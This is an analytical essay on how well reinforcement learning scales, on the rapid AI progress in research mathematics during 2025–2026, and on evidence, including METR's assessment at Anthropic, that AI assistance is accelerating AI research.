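Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that even a predictable return can be poor. The paper compares extra reinforcement learning with extra test-time compute, starting from the two graphs of AIME accuracy that OpenAI published with o1. The original graphs omitted the amounts of compute, but a later version shows that each covers about a hundredfold increase in compute.

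Ord read off these slopes:

- 100 times more test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase.
- 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%, or between 16 and 17 points for each tenfold increase.

The slope for reinforcement learning is about half the slope for test-time compute, so reinforcement learning needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in test-time compute, or about four in reinforcement learning. This is the basis for Ord's headline figure that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as 100 times more test-time compute.

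Two later charts show the same pattern. In the chart from o3's launch, accuracy on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. OpenAI also compared the models at different answer lengths, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. Since o3 had about ten times more reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in training again improved scores roughly as much as a threefold increase in thinking tokens.

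Ord then extends the argument to pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more test-time compute. If so, matching the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. Ord calculates that an increase of this size for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, would require replacing every chip in its data centre with five new data centres and using all the world's electricity for five years.

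The direction of the comparison is well supported, but the exact numbers are uncertain because small errors in a slope become large errors in the multiplier. Ord's own rounded readings give a multiplier of about 4,300 from the o1 graph, rather than 10,000, and about 7,400 from the o3 chart. If the true slope were 20 points for each tenfold increase, the multiplier would be 1,000. The million-fold figure is even less certain, because it multiplies this uncertainty by another, and one of the estimates behind it comes from board games.

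Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that a better training recipe can change the slope. ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as plain GRPO's, though at far smaller scales than o1's. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was still a small share of its costs.

Readers raised another objection in the comments on *How well does RL scale* (2025), a forum version of the essay. More thinking time improves a given model only up to a limit, and reinforcement learning raises that limit. On that view, an exchange rate between the two makes sense only for tasks the model could solve either way. An untrained model might never match a trained one, however long it ran, and the voting experiments with GPT-4o support this.

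The same discussion suggested that the slope is shallow partly because answers grow longer during training. Ord had linked the slope to how little a model learns from one reward at the end of a long answer, the subject of an earlier essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A commenter replied that a constant inefficiency shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without flattening it. For the slope to fall, training has to become less efficient as it goes on, as it would if answers grew longer. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope. This suggests that keeping answers short during training would make the slope steeper.

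A lab pays for training once but for inference every time somebody uses the model, so comparing compute alone doesn't show which is cheaper. Ord accepts that the step from o1 to o3 was good value by this measure. If it raised reinforcement learning from 1% of the pretraining budget to 10%, the total training cost rose by only about 9%, whereas getting the same improvement from longer answers would have tripled the cost of every reply.

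### How much of the gain is longer reasoning

Ord also argues that most of the improvement from reasoning models has come from letting them think for longer. Ord compared two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7, assuming that the second was built on the first. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it the older model fell. That gap is the gain from training when answers are the same length. The rest of the improvement came from reasoning up to about 30 times longer.

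| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in MATH | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This is persuasive about who pays, since a user who wants the full improvement has to buy a lot more tokens. It is less persuasive about what caused the improvement, because reinforcement learning taught the newer model to use the extra tokens, as it had with o1 and R1. Ord accepts this point and regards longer reasoning as possibly the most important legacy of reinforcement learning.

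Comparing models at equal answer length, as well as at their best, helps explain a steep climb in capability. If the gain nearly vanishes at equal length, further progress of this kind will need ever longer and more expensive answers. Two pieces of evidence suggest that gains depend less on answer length than that.

Meta trained Muse Spark with a penalty on thinking time. On tests such as the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. Newer models can also need fewer tokens than older ones to reach the same score. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December 2025. After accounting for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost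 fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, for AI in general, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year.

New capabilities can still be expensive, though, even as older ones get cheaper. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that harder tasks often need more steps, and that a model trained to do those tasks will be expensive to run at first.

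### Fast growth happens once

Ord's strongest point is that a technique that starts as a tiny part of the training budget can grow enormously before the total rises noticeably. This holds even if the exchange rate is badly off. The table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the total if pretraining stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
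|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Increasing reinforcement learning compute until it matches pretraining at most doubles total training compute. After that, a tenfold increase soon requires nearly ten times as much compute overall. If a technique uses a share s of training compute and the total grows by a factor g in a year, the technique's compute can grow by at most g ÷ s. For example, if the total grew fourfold in a year (a hypothetical rate), a technique with a 1% share could grow up to 400-fold, one with a 50% share up to eightfold, and one that already used nearly all the compute only about fourfold.

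If returns are log-linear, a year of 100-fold growth in reinforcement learning compute improves capability more than three times as much as a year of fourfold growth. But rising costs limit how long such fast growth can continue. Ord estimated in November 2025 that reinforcement learning compute had already grown about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that another million-fold increase would multiply that total by a million. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord applies the same limit to every kind of compute scaling.

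How close the labs are to this limit is uncertain, because they seldom publish the split:

- **DeepSeek-R1-Zero:** Khatri and colleagues put its reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pretraining compute.
- **Grok 4:** a chart from xAI's launch in July 2025 suggests that reinforcement learning had roughly caught up with pretraining. The chart has no numbers on it.
- **Composer 1.5:** Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, disclosed that it spent more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). That is the clearest case of reinforcement learning in the lead, but a specialised coding model may not be typical.

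Ord guessed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet using quite as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but were probably close. If he was right, most of the cheap growth in reinforcement learning was over by the start of 2026.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also depends on whether it is measured in chip time or in calculations. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where most of the work is generating attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, a lab that splits its chip time equally between the two does only a third of its calculations in reinforcement learning.

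A lab can make room for more fast growth in reinforcement learning in a few ways. A much larger pretraining run lowers the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed the problems that held its pretraining back. A more efficient recipe gets more out of the same chips. Labs can also take compute from experiments, since Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it examined. If final runs take 25% of that compute, for example, moving the rest into them would allow one more fourfold increase, but the lab would lose the experiments that find better recipes.

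## Mathematics from the 2025 Olympiad to the open problems of 2026

AI progress in mathematics sped up during 2026. In July 2025 the best models reached gold-medal level in a contest for school students, and by December 2026 AI had settled several of the most famous open problems in the subject. This is the steepest public climb so far, and it should suit the scaling account best, because a computer can check a formal proof automatically. But if most of the cheap growth in reinforcement learning compute was over by the start of 2026, as Ord guessed, progress from that source should have slowed during the year.

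### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each set of three. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in prose, and three former medallists marked each one and agreed it was correct. For the sixth problem, the model wrote that it had not found a solution.

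Three of its developers, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, outlined the method in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They had applied general-purpose reinforcement learning to tasks that are hard to verify. They also ran agents in parallel and let the model think for about 100 minutes, whereas models a year earlier had thought for a few seconds. Brown called Wei's training method a "new technique" and recalled a fair amount of scepticism about it inside OpenAI. The developers did not say how they scored proofs during training, or which base model and how much compute they used.

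The most important missing detail is how OpenAI scored proofs in training. RLVR needs an automatic check, and no simple script can grade a proof written in prose. If OpenAI found a reliable way to reward such proofs, it had a new learning signal. That would count as a new paradigm only if scaling up the old method on a realistic budget could not have matched the results.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, is a good test of that condition. AlphaProof learned from problems written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A language model translated ordinary maths problems into millions of formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Whenever Lean verified a proof, training made the steps that led to it more likely. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations, including easier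 ones, and trained on them before returning to the original.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the contest's hardest. Together with a companion program for geometry, it scored one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, the startup Harmonic reported gold-level results on the 2025 problems for Aristotle, which also writes its proofs in Lean. Training on automatically checked proofs could reach the same level, so OpenAI's technique was probably not essential to this part of the climb. It could matter more for work that nobody can state in Lean, which is one reason the developers gave for using prose.

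OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems 14 months after the 2025 Olympiad. These are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and they have occupied whole fields for decades. Alex Wei had expected the next steps after the Olympiad to take much longer, and thought the Millennium Prize problems were "still very far away". An Olympiad problem takes a brilliant student about an hour and a half, while a research result takes perhaps 1,500 hours.

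### The Erdős problems

Most of the early research results came from questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects these questions on a website, and they range from forgotten puzzles to famous conjectures. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving the problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Their first success, on problem 333, turned out to repeat a result that Erdős had published in 1977. In January 2026 they solved problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody found an earlier proof.

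The hobbyists had learned to present a problem to the model as easier than it was, because the model made little progress when they told it that the answer was unknown. Price also had fresh copies of the chatbot check each solution repeatedly, which amounted to adding test-time compute by hand.

Scientific American reported that much of the AI help at this stage was an advanced form of literature search. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, adds that many advances came from general-purpose models without special mathematical training, and that the models were still mostly reworking known techniques. The lack of special training mildly supports the scaling account, since it suggests that general improvements were enough.

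The first historically important result came on 20 May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In 1946, Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements that exceed the limit, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honour, wrote that a human paper with this proof would have deserved publication in one of the field's leading journals. OpenAI described the model only as unreleased and said that it produced the result during an evaluation.

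Anthropic's models were improving too. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture concerns when a polynomial transformation has a polynomial inverse.

### Ten results in August and a controlled test

On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers an unusually wide range of subjects:

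| Subject | What the model proved |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Tighter upper limits on how much of a high-dimensional space equal balls can fill |
| Codes | Exponentially better limits on how many codewords can stay a given distance apart |
| Non-sofic groups | Groups exist that finite permutations cannot approximate |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Different groups of a certain kind can share the same von Neumann algebra |
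| Arithmetic circuits | Computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes a formula of size at least of order n⁴/log n |
| Quantum games | If two players cannot always win a game, their chance of winning many parallel copies falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Even approximating the nearest point of a lattice is computationally hard |
| Ehrhart's conjecture | The largest volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior lattice point |
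| Ramsey numbers | The largest network with no single-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours |
| Extremal graph theory | Answers to two Erdős questions about how many links a network can have while avoiding given patterns |

OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Willison (2026) read the figure as $2,000 per problem, but even that would be very little for results of this quality. The model produced the arguments, and people prepared the manuscripts with its help. Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. OpenAI also gave no details of Astra's training.

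Unlike the announcements, *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports results on problems chosen before the models were tested. Bloom picked 68 open conjectures, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a complete Lean proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none.

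Two out of 68 looks like a small lead, but Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets:

| Problem | Subject | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Colouring networks that are nearly two-colourable | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs of numbers | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | How tightly packed whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum | 2 of 4 |
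| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Possible growth rates for networks that avoid a pattern | 1 of 3 |

Astra solved the first two problems so reliably that luck is unlikely to explain its lead on them. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures. These extra experiments brought the total cost to over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test.

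### Navier–Stokes in September

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean version, that this can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company launched the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. It gave all the open ones, and some easier problems, to agents running on a new internal model. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to solve a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other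 Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes.

The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working at once. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, and the group finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

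The agents produced the mathematical argument, but people steered the search. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, including both the claim that flows stay smooth and the claim that they can break down. They gave the agents the Euler solution, encouraged groups to try different approaches, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share each group's best ideas with the others.

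Human mathematicians had also laid some of the groundwork. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They used existing models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and extended a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before it was released, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used entirely different means from theirs, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

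Buckmaster and Alpöge had their main proof on 15 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI began training the new model. Experts working with older models had therefore come fairly close, so the jump to Navier–Stokes looks smaller when measured from their proof than from an Olympiad medal.

### What caused the "step change"

OpenAI said it decided to try the Millennium problems partly because of a "step change" in its internal model's performance, which it described on social media as a "step-function improvement on many benchmarks". It did not give a cause in either statement or in its announcement of further results in October. OpenAI said it had been training the model since 28 August, and that training was continuing and performance was still rising. Partway through the Navier–Stokes effort, it switched to a version of the model that had been trained further.

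Pretraining a frontier model normally takes weeks or months, yet by 1 September, four days into training, the model was good enough to prompt the effort. The training that began on 28 August was therefore probably a later stage, such as reinforcement learning, applied to an existing base model. If so, an ordinary run on a much better base model would explain the result as well as a new training method would. A better base model is a strong candidate because OpenAI's pretraining losses had been falling faster since February, but the company has not published an ablation that would distinguish between the two explanations.

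According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese report of an interview about the result, Brown attributed the improvement mainly to a strong general-purpose model and gave the team of agents at most 10% of the credit. His judgement is more believable because he works on multi-agent systems and had good reason to emphasise them.

### Agent teams and single agents

In the interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Brown how such teams work. Brown described them as a way to add test-time compute in parallel. Reasoning models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so a lab divides the work among many agents. A team uses compute less efficiently than a single agent because no agent has all of the context. Brown also conceded that there is little good science on teams of this size.

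If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, a single agent at the same pace would need about 100 years to do as much thinking. Patel calculated that one person working full-time would take about 4,000 years to think the equivalent of 130 billion tokens.

A month later OpenAI got far more results with far less compute. On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by its internal frontier model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

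*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that three hours of Pro uses 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes group averaged 13 million tokens per agent, so one October result took about as much thinking as one of the group's 10,000 agents. Even if each of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI tried in October had used 20 million tokens, the total would have been 80 billion, well below the Navier–Stokes group's total of about 130 billion.

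The hundreds of October results from single agents are the best evidence that the model itself had improved. A huge team of agents may have been necessary for Navier–Stokes, but it cannot explain these results. Three hours is still a lot of thinking compared with earlier models, so test-time compute also contributed. Separating the two effects would require running an older model on the same problems for the same three hours, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

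### The Riemann hypothesis and four-dimensional spheres

One October result did not come from the standard procedure. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, these zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians knew only that their real parts lie between 0 and 1 and that there are no zeros in a thin, narrowing region at each edge. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out any below 1/8. Leech and colleagues note that the proof's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

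In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the full Riemann hypothesis. In early December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in papers reported by the technology site GeekRadar. The conjecture was that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly, and the proof-checking program Lean has checked the main result.

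These two results show that the climb continued after September, but not why, since either a better model or more computation could have produced them.

### Attempts behind each success

Lists of solved problems exaggerate progress when nobody publishes the failures. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Tao added that outsiders often don't know the costs, how much people helped, or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Some figures are available:

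| Effort | Problems tried | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's agent, May 2026 | 353 formal statements of Erdős problems | 9 |
| OpenAI's ten advances, August | Not disclosed | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 |
| OpenAI's Millennium effort, September | All the open Millennium problems and some others | Navier–Stokes and Euler |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 |

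The rates (2.5% in May, 3% for Astra, 9% in October) can't be read as a trend, because the problems were too different. DeepMind's agent tried the problems that volunteers had already written in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom report that its nine statements cover only seven problems, of which it unambiguously resolved four. Bloom's 68 problems were the hardest and most interesting that remained after AI had solved some of the others. Leech and colleagues mention a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement, next to which the October rate could look like a decline.

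According to OpenAI, 63% of the 372 results in the October total solve the problem completely, which is about 6% of the problems it tried, and another 27% solve special cases. Lean had fully checked 42% of the results by the time Leech and colleagues wrote. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, a low error rate for new research mathematics.

A fixed set of problems gives a fairer comparison. All 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős were open in August. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17, many in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra had solved five, and only with repeated attempts. The 17 include anyone's solution at any cost, so they don't give a success rate for the newer model. But Bloom chose the problems before anyone knew which would be solved, so picking easy ones afterwards cannot explain the increase.

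### How each account reads the sequence

Defenders of the scaling account can point out that proofs are long and a single serious error ruins one, so small gains in reliability produce sudden success. Astra's results on the 68 conjectures are consistent with this argument. It solved two every time, three sometimes and the rest never, which suggests that it is advancing gradually through increasingly difficult problems.

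The three in the middle are also the kind of problem a model can learn from under GRPO, and Lean can check every attempt, but training on them would be expensive. Astra's cheaper solution to problem 1 cost $405, so one update on one problem, using a group of 16 attempts of that size, would cost about $6,500 at retail prices. Labs pay less than retail and may get most of the benefit from easier problems, but the scaling account holds only if this kind of training stays affordable as the problems get harder.

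The companies' similar timing also supports the scaling account. Alpöge used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture about two weeks before OpenAI's ten results. If one secret idea had caused the climb, the company that had it should have pulled further ahead, unless both companies found it at about the same time.

The case for a breakthrough rests on OpenAI's "new technique" of 2025 and on the speed of the later steps. Brown estimated that the time humans need for the problems models could solve had grown about tenfold a year, from 5 seconds for grade-school problems to 100 minutes for the Olympiad. Brown had expected models to solve a Millennium problem in about 2028, so Navier–Stokes came roughly two years early. That would be a break from the trend on this measure, but the evidence is a single success that used enormous test-time compute and built on human groundwork.

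Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the 2025 technique is still in use, or whether the August 2026 model added another. The results from this period clearly show that general-purpose models got much better at mathematics in 2026, and that larger teams of agents explain only part of the improvement. They are much weaker evidence about the cause, because everything OpenAI has disclosed could be explained by a better base model combined with either more reinforcement learning or a new learning signal.

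### Proving is only part of mathematics

In his essay *Mathematics is more than proof*, Toby Ord, whose estimates of the returns to reinforcement learning are fairly pessimistic, also cautions against reading too much into the proofs. In every case so far, a person had already stated the problem and decided it was worth solving. Adamczewski and Bloom make a related point about their own test, and cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Brown also said in 2025 that models still struggled to come up with good problems, but he saw no fundamental barrier.

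Work also remains after a proof exists. Mathematicians substantially improved the unit distance result within weeks, and Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Bloom now sees many AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read.

The steepest gains have therefore come in the part of mathematics where results can be checked most clearly. RLVR can reward a model for proving a given statement, but rewarding it for choosing a good question would require a judgement that mathematicians may take years to form. Patel is more impressed by the speed of the climb and cites it as a major reason for expecting AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. Brown is more cautious about comparing mathematics with AI research, because mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, whereas AI research also needs experiments,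 many of which have to run one after another.

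## Faster progress at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's mathematical results could have come from a better base model, more reinforcement learning or a new learning signal, and only the company's internal records could show which. Some internal records came out in late 2026, when METR published what it had learned from eleven weeks at Anthropic and both companies published their models' pretraining losses. These records point to two different accelerations. Anthropic's benchmark scores have climbed about twice as fast since late 2025, and OpenAI's base models have improved much faster since early 2026.

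### How the ECI works

METR's main public evidence on Anthropic comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The ECI works somewhat like an IQ score. A statistical model gives every AI model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, and looks for the values that best reproduce the known results. In its basic form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, and the index keeps rising after models have mastered the older ones. But the index's unit is a convention, so ten more points at the top of the scale don't necessarily mean the same practical improvement as ten at the bottom.

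Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less reliable than the later one. Epoch AI reports a smaller acceleration, of 40% in October 2024, in METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete.

The industry's best score shows no second break in the first half of 2026. These are some of the record-setting models that Epoch AI lists:

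| Model | Company | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 |

That is 12.5 points in ten months, or about 15 a year, the same pace as since 2024. The second half of the year looks faster. A commenter called ptd, replying to Lifland (2026) in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, quotes an ECI of 173 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released about five months after Fable 5. A rise of 10.5 points in that time would be about 25 a year, but each score has a margin of error of around 3 points.

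### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute for each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

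METR's published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways to analyse them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

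The judgement covers only well-specified tasks. RLVR improves performance most on such tasks because they tend to have checkable answers, so the speed-up could be smaller on messier work.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but the public cannot check its reasons because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for one.

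Anthropic's own estimates had also been close to two. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk.

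### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if AI assistance doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

In Cotra's model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same compute. On a logarithmic scale, the two contributions are added together. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while compute grows as before, the multipliers have to contribute three units, so researchers must improve them three times as fast. If the multipliers had already contributed two-thirds of progress, 2.5 times as fast would be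 enough.

Finding new multipliers takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the initial requirement at four to nine times. The requirement then rises because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

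Self-reports are a weak check, though, and the result depends heavily on how much labour is assumed to matter relative to experiments. If experiments mattered twice as much as labour, tripling the rate of discovery would take 27 times the labour, and a twelvefold speed-up would fall well short.

OpenAI's data give some reason to think experiments are a bottleneck. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that researchers there increased their token use by about 900% after July 2026 and code per contributor rose about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI assistance had doubled progress at one company, the other should be seeing a large effect too. This is a reasonable but not strong reason to doubt the 80% figure, because OpenAI's researchers may be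 running better experiments rather than more of them, and the company's base models did improve unusually fast in 2026.

Other causes involve neither AI assistance nor a new technique. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that METR's report redacts, identifying it only as a "non-AI factor". Anthropic also had far more money to spend on people and experiments. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year.

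If METR's attribution is right, the acceleration probably didn't come from a single technique. Faster researchers could have found many modest improvements to pretraining, reinforcement learning and the software around them. Progress could then be this steep without a breakthrough, but scaling RLVR would explain only part of it.

### One speed-up per company

nostalgebraist's rival explanation starts from a puzzle about the industry's best score. If reasoning training doubled the pace in 2024 and AI assistance doubled it again in 2025, the frontier should be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. nostalgebraist says that it isn't. Instead, each company sped up once. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 put it in the lead for long enough that its trend became the frontier's trend. Anthropic's came in late 2025, from a slightly higher starting slope, which allowed it to catch up and take the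 lead. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because agents were not good enough then, so nostalgebraist doubts that the second needs that explanation.

The scores in the table above support the premise, at least up to June 2026. METR's figure also supports it, though it drops to 1.4 when all developers are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Another possible reason, based on nostalgebraist's argument, is that OpenAI was already on its faster trend from 2024, so including its models makes the earlier period look faster and the later speed-up smaller.

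Figures that Anthropic published in December make it possible to look at reasoning training more directly. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss but different capability scores, the difference probably arose after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these figures:

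| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
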